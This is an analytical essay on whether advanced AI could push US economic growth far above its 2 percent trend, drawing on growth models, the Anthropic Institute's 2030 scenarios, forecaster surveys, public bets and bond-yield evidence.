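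Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century, meaning growth of 30 percent a year, above 10 percent. He multiplies a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that it would then cause such growth. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow. He made these estimates in 2021, and progress in AI since then should change his estimate of when AI arrives far more than five more years of GDP data would.

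The trend provides a little evidence about the second number, because automating part of the work has not lifted growth above 2 percent for long. If machines could do nearly everything, how much the remaining tasks held back the economy would depend on what they were and how essential they were. The record before 1880 offers a partial precedent, because the workforce then expanded with output, as a workforce of machines could, but that period also has the worst data.

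## How AI could break the trend, and what could hold it

Growth has so far depended on people, and investment can't multiply them. If a country doubles its stock of machines without doubling its workforce, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Machines that could do the work themselves would remove this limit. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds that standard growth models often predict explosive growth by default when AI can replace people in most or all tasks.

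### When machines can do the work

A common textbook model is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is TFP, K is capital, L is labour and α is the weight of capital. Doubling the capital stock alone raises output by 26 percent if α is one third, by 87 percent if it is 0.9, and by 100 percent if it is 1. Higher TFP also lets a country afford more machines, which raise output again. If the country invests a constant share of its output, GDP per person grows in the long run at about

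TFP growth / (1 − α)

The table assumes TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, the average for American private business since 1950.

| Weight of capital, α | Long-run growth in GDP per person |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 0.8 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 1 | keeps rising |

The first row is close to the historical trend. In the last row, output no longer depends on people, as in the simplest endogenous growth theory. Growth then equals output per unit of capital times the share of output invested, minus the share of capital that wears out.

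Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with capital worth 2.5 years of output, investment of 20 percent of output and depreciation of 5 percent a year. Each dollar of capital therefore corresponds to 0.4 dollars of annual output. If machines no more productive than today's capital replaced every worker, growth would hardly change, at 0.4 × 20 − 5 = 3 percent a year. If the machines produced twice as much per dollar, growth would be 11 percent, and at four times as much it would be 27 percent.

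That theory's failure after the Second World War is good evidence that returns to capital diminish when people do much of the work, but it doesn't show whether they would diminish if people did little of it.

The record is evidence against assuming that automation raises α. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. If spending on each task had stayed the same after machines took it over, capital's share would probably have risen much more, even allowing for large errors in this rough estimate.

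### When AI does the research

In semi-endogenous growth theory, growth stays steady only while research effort keeps rising, and in the past it rose because countries trained more researchers. If AI did the research, effort could rise with output instead:

more ideas → more output → more AI research → more ideas

Diminishing returns decide whether this loop speeds growth up without limit. Let γ be the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises if research effort is permanently 1 percent higher. Let η be the percentage by which research effort rises if the stock of ideas is 1 percent higher. An extra 1 percent of ideas then eventually leads to a further

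Φ = γ × η

percent. If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop is smaller than the last. If it is above 1, each round is larger, and growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts γ at about 0.35, based on work by Bloom and his co-authors. If people do the work and research gets a fixed share of output, η is about 1, so Φ is only about 0.35. Automation raises η because new ideas also improve the machines, and the extra output pays for more machines.

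Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ in two ways, both with γ at one third. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, η is 2.8 and Φ is 0.95. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, η is about 6 and Φ is 2.06, which leads to explosive growth. When Φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate is

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1 percent a year, this gives a growth rate of 1 percent for a Φ of 0.5, 9 percent for 0.9 and 19 percent for 0.95. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell 0.9 from 0.95, or to rule out a value above 1. The economy could also take more than a century to approach these rates.

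World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports another calibration, in which automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough to cause explosive growth and automating 8 percent doubles the growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware. These thresholds are hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's count, in which machines took over another 48 percent of tasks after 1950 and growth did not accelerate. Either the count overstates past automation, or the calibration leaves out something that held growth back.

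The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises the opposite objection, citing Bloom's finding that research productivity halves every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must grow by about 5.5 percent a year to keep growth constant. AI research effort could grow much faster, at least for a while, and growth would then rise even with Φ below 1.

The historical record is the best available evidence about γ, since it shows how much extra growth came from a large increase in the number of researchers, but it provides almost no evidence about η in an economy where machines do the research.

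### Weak links

Speeding up most tasks may do little for total output if the others, the weak links, stay slow. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about 10 × σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price, so the cheaper task's share of spending falls.

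Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the most extreme case. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the multiple is 1/(1 − s). A journey in several stages works the same way. If one stage takes a third of the total time, speeding it up can raise the average speed by at most 50%, even if that stage becomes instantaneous.

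Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti use one third as a rough share for all cognitive work people do. The table also includes a 90 percent share. Its last column shows what happens if workers and machines no longer needed move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well.

| Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
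| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The formula leaves out such moves, so it understates the possible gain. If everyone moved, the exponent would rise to 1/(1 − σ), which squares the multiple when σ is one half. The true gain is probably between these two estimates, since not every accountant can become an electrician.

All of these effects raise the level of output once, so their effect on growth depends on how quickly they arrive. A 1.5-fold increase spread over 20 years adds 2 percentage points to growth each year. Growing 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent for 20 years would make output 4.5 times as large as it would otherwise have been. With σ at one half, reaching that multiple requires infinite productivity in tasks worth 78 percent of spending if the freed resources stay idle, or 53 percent if they all move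 to other tasks.

Some tasks may always need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples are running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks make up 5 percent of the total and AI makes all the others infinitely productive, output rises only 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. In their model, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5 percent a year, well below the 2 percent trend.

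### What past automation says about substitution

Economists disagree about σ, partly because they have to infer it from broader data. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on evidence about how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates include values both below and above 1.

The historical trend is evidence on this question because growth stayed near 2 percent while computing became enormously cheaper. If σ were far above 1, computers would have taken a rapidly growing share of spending. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, their share of income in private business has instead fallen since about 2000. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, describes IT's share of the economy as broadly constant for decades, which would put the elasticity of demand for computing near 1. The difference between a falling share and a constant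 one matters a great deal in practice, because weak links no longer limit output once σ reaches 1.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If AI and robots can do every task, cheap machines can speed up even the slowest ones. The blog also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect. We therefore can't use the computer era to predict how many tasks AI will leave to people.

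Jones and Tonetti simulate both possibilities in a March 2026 draft. In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and GDP per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. For the next 75 years, the path looks the same whether or not machines can eventually do every task. Growth data could therefore stay close to the trend for decades even if growth were eventually going to explode.

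In the second simulation, the gap is 9.5 points a year, as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The economy hasn't followed this simulation so far, since the simulation begins with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the current American rate.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. Jones expects weak links to delay the gains but not prevent them. In the published version of his essay, which 冷眸 (2026) translated as *AI与我们的经济未来*, he writes that growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

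### Models in which growth speeds up sooner

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case for growth about ten times faster than today's. They identify three reasons to expect it if AI can broadly replace human labour:

- An AI workforce can grow with output. This would restore the increasing returns that, on Davidson's account, drove growth before birth rates fell.
- The AI workforce could expand very quickly, since it grows as fast as people can build computers to run it.
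- Automating many tasks within a short period would produce a large one-off rise in output.

They then examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and a slow pace of automation. They conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. That is a weaker claim than saying such growth is likely, and several obstacles that would not prevent it alone could still do so together. They do not estimate how much each would reduce growth, but instead ask how extreme a bottleneck would have to be to prevent explosive growth.

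Epoch AI later built GATE, a computer model of AI investment, automation and growth. Epoch's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The modellers write that they were surprised by such large effects well before full automation.

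GATE does include weak links, and its default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. Growth can still be fast if automation happens quickly. By the formula with moving workers, infinite productivity in tasks worth 30 percent of spending makes output about 2.5 times as large at that σ. This adds 3 percentage points to annual growth if it takes 30 years, and 20 points if it takes five. Fast and slow forecasts may therefore differ mainly in how quickly they assume automation happens, and less in σ.

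The American record provides some evidence for the slow forecasts. Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect, largely because owners had to rebuild their factories. But customers don't need new buildings to use AI for office work, although the AI does need data centres and power.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu replies that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. This is weak evidence about growth at the technological frontier, but it shows that an economy can build, train workers and reorganise at that pace when the technology is already proven. The US trend can't show this, because the US has not had a similar backlog of proven technology to install since it became the frontier.

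### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The paper by Korinek and colleagues presents three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. It comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic as a paid employee from June 2026.

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. For each scenario, the economists choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it on those tasks, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment, with σ set to one half.

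| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
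| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

To a first approximation, the gain in TFP is labour's share of income multiplied by the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of that work done with AI, and the logarithm of the productivity gain. For the extreme scenario this is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percent, and the exact solution is 13.4 percent. GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP, mainly because AI takes over work from people and firms build far more capital to do it. By 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

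The 15.4 percent growth rate is for a single year. In the model, GDP rises by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or about 10 percent a year. Most of this growth comes from AI spreading to more work, which can't go on forever because the model limits AI to cognitive tasks. Keeping growth near 15 percent for decades would require something else, such as capable robots or much faster research.

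Faster research contributes almost nothing in these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been. Research funding rises with GDP, and a one-off increase in funding takes decades to have its full effect. Korinek and colleagues call this result "likely a lower bound", because in their model new ideas don't lead to further automation. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which would raise growth, and financial crises and catastrophic risks, which could lower it.

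The scenarios depend most on how far and how fast AI spreads. All three begin in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14 percent of tasks and doing 10 percent of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. That 1.4 percent share would have to rise about 3-fold by 2030 in the modest scenario, 9-fold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one. Steam, electricity and computers offer no precedent for a technology spreading through so much of the economy in under four years, though individual AI products have spread much faster than those technologies did.

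Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how rapidly AI's capabilities increase and spread through the economy. But if growth did not speed up in that time, that would not settle whether AI will raise it later. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, note that AI investment has surged since late 2022 while American TFP growth has stayed close to its historical average. They consider this consistent with the early part of a productivity J-curve, but it is equally consistent with AI's effect staying small.

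### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep improving very fast but doubt that growth will follow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They don't dispute that standard theory allows an explosion, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. (Moll and Imas have also bet money on slower growth.)

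They suggest starting with an estimate of how much richer people will be in 15 years. Twice as rich means growth of 4.7 percent a year, and ten times as rich means 16.6 percent. Growth of 10 percent would make people about four times as rich. This method helps forecasters notice what a growth rate implies before they propose it. But it shows only what seems plausible to us, and a forecaster in 1820 would have found the growth of the next two centuries implausible.

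Moll and Imas list five conditions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth.

1. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. The best reply is that some models need much less. GATE and the extreme scenario both produce very fast growth with AI doing about 30 percent of tasks, and the extreme scenario includes no new robots. Both still need automation to be fast, and on speed the historical record supports Moll and Imas.

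2. People must keep spending heavily on what AI automates. They may instead spend more on personal services, land and other things that machines can't supply cheaply. This is the weak-links argument, and the falling income share of computers supports it. But weak links limit how much output can rise in total, and that limit may be high. If machines could do 90 percent of work by value, and σ were one half, output could rise tenfold. That is enough for 10 percent growth instead of 2 percent for about 30 years.

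3. Someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. In Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), Diane Coyle similarly criticises most economic studies of AI for ignoring what people would want the extra output for. The usual reply is that output is also someone's income. In the extreme scenario, however, almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Their income is 81 percent higher than without AI, while total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher. The owners would have to spend or invest it, or governments would have to redistribute it. The American economy recovered fully from the collapse in demand of the 1930s, which is mildly reassuring, but workers received a much larger share of income then than they would in this scenario.

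4. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much economic value. Jones makes a related point, that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits, because damage to one essential link can stop the whole chain. In reply, one attack would lower the level of output without changing its long-run growth rate. Cutting growth from 15 to 10 percent would take damage that lowered output by a further 4 percent every year. The trend shows that growth can resume after depressions and wars, but it is silent on how often AI could cause disasters or how large they would be.

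5. AI must automate research and make technology advance explosively. The evidence on falling research productivity suggests that this will be hard. But the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no help from faster research, so this condition isn't necessary for a few years of double-digit growth. It matters much more for growth that continues after AI has spread through the economy.

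A list of conditions can make an outcome seem less likely than it is if readers treat the conditions as independent. These five are linked, because AI that automated research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, and might help design better defences against cyberattacks. If each had a 60 percent chance, all five would hold only 8 percent of the time if they were independent, but more often if meeting one made the others more likely. Moll and Imas give no probabilities, so the list is best read as a set of ways a growth explosion could fail.

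## Forecasts and bets on AI and growth in 2026

Most people who forecast AI's economic effects still start from past growth and adjust it a little. The broadest survey of them is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and his co-authors released in March 2026. They surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with unusually accurate records, and the general public. In all five groups, the median forecast was that total US GDP would grow 2.5 percent a year.

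### Five groups and three scenarios

Respondents also made forecasts for three scenarios, which differ in what AI can do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people can today:

- Slow: AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: it handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- Rapid: it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does years of research in months or days.

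Economists on average gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61 percent, but even in the rapid scenario they expected GDP to grow only 3.5 percent a year.

These forecasts are for total GDP, so we have to subtract population growth before comparing them with the 2 percent trend, which is per person. Population growth averaged 1.1 percent a year after the war but has slowed a lot, and in the table we assume 0.4 percent from now on.

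| Forecast | Growth in total GDP | Growth in GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| Typical official and private forecasts, long run | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Typical official and private forecasts, medium run | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Survey median, all five groups | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| All experts, rapid scenario | about 4% | about 3.6% |

The median forecast almost exactly matches the old 2 percent trend. Since the usual forecasts are below that trend, respondents may expect AI to keep growth at 2 percent rather than raise it above that. The economists' figure for the rapid scenario matches American growth in the 1960s. Output per worker would have to grow roughly half a percentage point a year faster than that figure, because the economists also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050.

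Economists whose forecasts stayed near the trend cited "historical base rates, adoption lags, demographic headwinds, policy responses", possible infrastructure bottlenecks, and the economic effects of earlier general-purpose technologies. Base rates, adoption lags and the history of electricity and computers shouldn't count as three separate arguments, because the evidence for all of them comes from a period when people did most of the work.

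The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the survey, published further results in the autumn. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), roughly four in five people in every group thought that life in late 2030 would broadly resemble life in 2026. The question was not about GDP, and life might look much the same whether GDP per person rose 8 percent over the four years, as it would at the trend rate, or 17 percent, as it would at 4 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent a year would raise it 46 percent, which would be harder to overlook. The institute's analysts also listed possible constraints on AI's spread, including limited supplies of energy and chips and the pace of data-centre construction.

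### Clark's $44 trillion economy

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that the US economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion. He conceded that this "sounds very outlandish" (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly*, 2026).

The figure matches the extreme scenario in the Anthropic Institute's model. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the path as $30.98 trillion in January 2026 and $44.44 trillion in January 2030, so annual growth is

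(44.44 / 30.98)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 9.4 percent

or about 9 percent per person. Inflation is not included, because Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* states GDP at 2025 prices. With inflation of 2.5 percent a year, the economy would be worth roughly $50 trillion in the dollars of 2030. Growth in 2026 has been close to the trend, so reaching the target now requires about 12 percent a year for three years.

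It is unclear whether this is a forecast. Korinek and colleagues, who built the model, write that their scenarios "are not predictions". Clark went further and said the number follows from the technology continuing to improve. He introduces the text of his lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) by saying he wanted the audience to expect "significant, rapid change". Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model understated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

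Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, asking what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, how often it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. With the typical answers as inputs, the model projects GDP 8 to 10 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, which implies growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. The public in Karger's survey expected 2.5 percent. The samples and dates differ, but the form of the question probably matters too. Anthropic didn't ask its respondents for a growth rate, and people who have to name one can fall back on a familiar figure.

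### One formula, two answers

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are 2.8 percentage points or less, and the other two are 18 and 30. The two high estimates come from models in which AI eventually automates all work, but Ege Erdil, lead author of the higher one, says he doesn't personally predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years. The list also mixes GDP, TFP and labour productivity, and covers different regions, so small differences between estimates mean little.

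Two of the lower estimates differ almost tenfold although they use the same formula. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get a median of 0.68 points. The formula is

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

Cunningham lists Acemoglu's first three inputs, and his total implies that the fourth is about 0.57:

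0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

or 0.7 percent over the decade. Aghion and Bunel's median adds up to 6.8 percent. The table shows how far Acemoglu's inputs would have to move to reach it. The last two columns are illustrations, not Aghion and Bunel's own inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | If only this input changed | If all three rose in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 192% | 42% |
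| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 220% | 49% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 259% | 57% |

None of the three can exceed 100 percent, so no single one explains the gap. Aghion and Bunel must have read the evidence more generously on at least two. Each of Acemoglu's numbers is open to dispute:

- Exposure. The 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do, and models have improved enormously since. Researchers at the Penn Wharton Budget Model put the share of GDP that generative AI could substantially affect at 40 percent.
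- Worth automating. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built around its own task. A general-purpose chatbot is much cheaper to adapt.
- Savings. Acemoglu thinks 27 percent may be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks cuts his ten-year total to 0.53 percent. On the other side, Aghion and Bunel cite workers whose productivity rose 14 percent in their first month with an AI assistant and about 25 percent after three months.

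The first two inputs now look too low to me, and the third could be too low or too high. Doubling the first two would raise Acemoglu's estimate to about 0.3 points a year, still less than half of Aghion and Bunel's.

Aghion and Bunel's second estimate assumes that AI will match earlier technologies. AI would then contribute 0.8 percentage points a year to growth if it resembles the American computer boom, and 1.3 if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe. But if AI only replaces the contribution from computers as that fades, Aghion and Bunel could be right about AI and total growth could still stay at 2 percent.

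### What do forecasters disagree about?

Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. If so, the dispute should shrink as new models arrive. Karger and his co-authors found instead that, in their data, most of the disagreement about the long run comes from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

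A forecaster's overall forecast should equal the average of the three scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities:

growth = p(slow) × g(slow) + p(moderate) × g(moderate) + p(rapid) × g(rapid)

Forecasters can disagree about the probability p of each scenario or the growth rate g within it, and a variance decomposition estimates how much of the spread in forecasts comes from each. Suppose an economist expects growth of 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario and 2.3 percent otherwise. Raising her probability of rapid progress from 0 to 100 percent adds only 1.2 percentage points to her forecast. If she kept that probability at 20 percent but expected 15 percent growth in the rapid scenario, her forecast would rise from 2.5 to 4.8 percent.

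Moll and Imas illustrate Karger's finding. They expect an explosion in AI capabilities but still forecast growth of 4 to 5 percent. They contrast this with the views of prominent AI insiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 percent or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas tells people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

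But employees of AI companies in Karger's survey had the same median forecast as everyone else, and forecasts differed more within groups than between them. The insiders who publish growth forecasts may be unusually bullish even for their industry, so Cunningham's explanation could fit the published forecasts better than the ones Karger collected.

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups differ in their starting beliefs, and notes that they still disagree widely even when they have incentives to agree. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth will need far more evidence of a break than someone who starts from ten thousand years of acceleration. This is compatible with Karger's result, because different starting beliefs about growth would appear in the survey as different values of g.

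### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 five people bet on this disagreement. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each on the same side. Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against them.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The comparison is with the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation, and if MacAskill wins, Moll pays a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

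The odds are four to one. If p is the probability of fast growth, that side breaks even when

4 × p = 1 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20 percent. This is not a shared estimate. If both sides bet to make money, MacAskill thinks the chance is above 20 percent and Moll thinks it is below. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) later listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on the other, and put Moll's possible loss at $80,000, so the bet seems to have grown since August.

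The threshold is very high. In the official annual figures, GDP per person last grew by more than 15 percent in a year during the Second World War. (Korinek and colleagues call growth of 15.4 percent "unprecedented", which is true only of peacetime.) In their extreme scenario, MacAskill would win the bet around the start of 2030. But if GDP per person grew by 10 percent every year from 2027 to 2033, it would almost double, and Moll would still win. The bet tests for explosive growth, so a win for Moll would be only weak evidence that the 2 percent trend had survived.

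*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet with an even higher threshold and a later deadline. Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent before 2043.

### What interest rates might reveal

Bond markets are another place to look for expectations of fast growth. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them, so in both cases borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Halperin later worked on Karger's survey.

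With the same values as before, the discount-rate formula from carbon policy gives a real interest rate of 2.6 percent if people expect growth of 2 percent a year, and 12.2 percent if they expect 10 percent. Yields on long-term inflation-protected US government bonds were below 2 percent when Chow and his co-authors wrote.

That is good evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but it says much less about whether they gave it a substantial chance. Suppose they thought there was a 20 percent chance of 10 percent growth for thirty years, and otherwise expected 2 percent. A bond that pays one dollar after thirty years would then be worth

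0.8 × e^(−0.026 × 30) + 0.2 × e^(−0.122 × 30) ≈ 0.37 dollars

which is a yield of 3.3 percent a year. A 20 percent chance of an economic explosion would raise the yield by only 0.7 points, because the bond's value comes almost entirely from the case in which growth stays normal. Government borrowing or central-bank policy could easily move yields by that much.

Expected growth may also fail to raise interest rates if most of the gains go to a few owners of capital. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI would save more, which would push rates down. And investors may be wrong, an error that could persist because anyone who spots it might have to wait decades to profit from it.

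In a more direct test in 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell. In a simple model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried about extreme outcomes. We would expect yields to rise if each release had made investors more confident of explosive growth.

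### Fast progress in AI, ordinary growth in output

AI improved very quickly in 2026. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as evidence that the capabilities explosion is already under way. Clark describes AI working at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. In software, AI agents often finish jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly what Karger's slow scenario described for 2030.

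AI has barely changed output growth so far, with GDP per person and output per hour both growing at close to their long-run averages. EconoTimes cites an estimate that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to GDP growth over the four quarters to September 2026, which suggests that more than half of the recent growth in total GDP may have come from building AI rather than using it. Such estimates can be too high if they don't subtract imported chips.

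One reading is that AI's effects on growth are still to come. In late 2025 only 18 percent of American firms used AI, and those firms used it for few of their tasks. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by no more than a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. If the model is right, we can't tell from today's GDP figures which scenario we are in.

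The other reading is that bottlenecks will keep the effects small. A proof in pure mathematics adds almost nothing to GDP until someone uses it in a product, and developing that product may be as slow as before. Korinek and colleagues cite field trials and leading firms in which AI made workers roughly 35 to 57 percent more productive at the tasks it affected. An estimate from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude implies a fivefold gain. The difference could come from checking and other work around the task, which would be a bottleneck, or from firms that haven't yet reorganised, which would be a lag.

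We could tell whether the problem is a lag or a bottleneck by following the firms that adopted AI first. Their gains should keep growing as they reorganise if it is a lag. If it is a bottleneck, their gains should level off even as the models improve, and wages should rise for the work AI can't do.

### What to look for by 2030

In a June 2026 presentation, Korinek listed "initial symptoms of take-off", such as money, chips, talent and energy flowing into AI, along with rapid advances in its abilities. These are already visible, but an investment boom that ends in disappointment would begin the same way.

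GDP itself will be informative only if AI's effect is large. Annual growth varies by 2.6 points, so chance alone could easily move GDP by 4.5 percent over three years. The modest scenario's gain of 1.6 percent by January 2030 would therefore be impossible to detect. The substantial scenario's 8.3 percent would be some evidence of an effect, and the extreme scenario's 32 percent would be obvious.

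24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026) reports Musk's guess for 2027, and the economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. One year at 3.3 percent would be weak evidence of a change in the trend, since GDP grew 4.7 percent in 1999. Five years at 4 percent would be stronger evidence, though still not conclusive.

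| Observation by 2030 | Favours a break | Favours the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP in January 2030, at 2025 prices | Above about $36.6 trillion, which takes growth of 5 percent a year from 2027 | Close to $33.6 trillion |
| Share of all work done with AI, 1.4% in mid-2026 | 12% or more, with output rising alongside | 12% or more, with little extra output |
| Productivity by industry | Grows fastest where firms use AI most | Shows no link with AI use |
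| Data-centre spending | Levels off, and growth stays high | Levels off, and growth falls back |
| Workers' share of income | Falls several points while output growth rises | Stays near its present level |

Slow growth would count against forecasts of a break from the trend only if AI became as capable as those forecasts assume. If AI reached Karger's rapid scenario by 2030 and GDP per person kept growing at near 2 percent a year for several years afterwards, even the economists' forecast of about 3 percent would look too high. If AI progress stalled instead, we would learn almost nothing from the same growth figures about how machines that could do most work would affect the economy.
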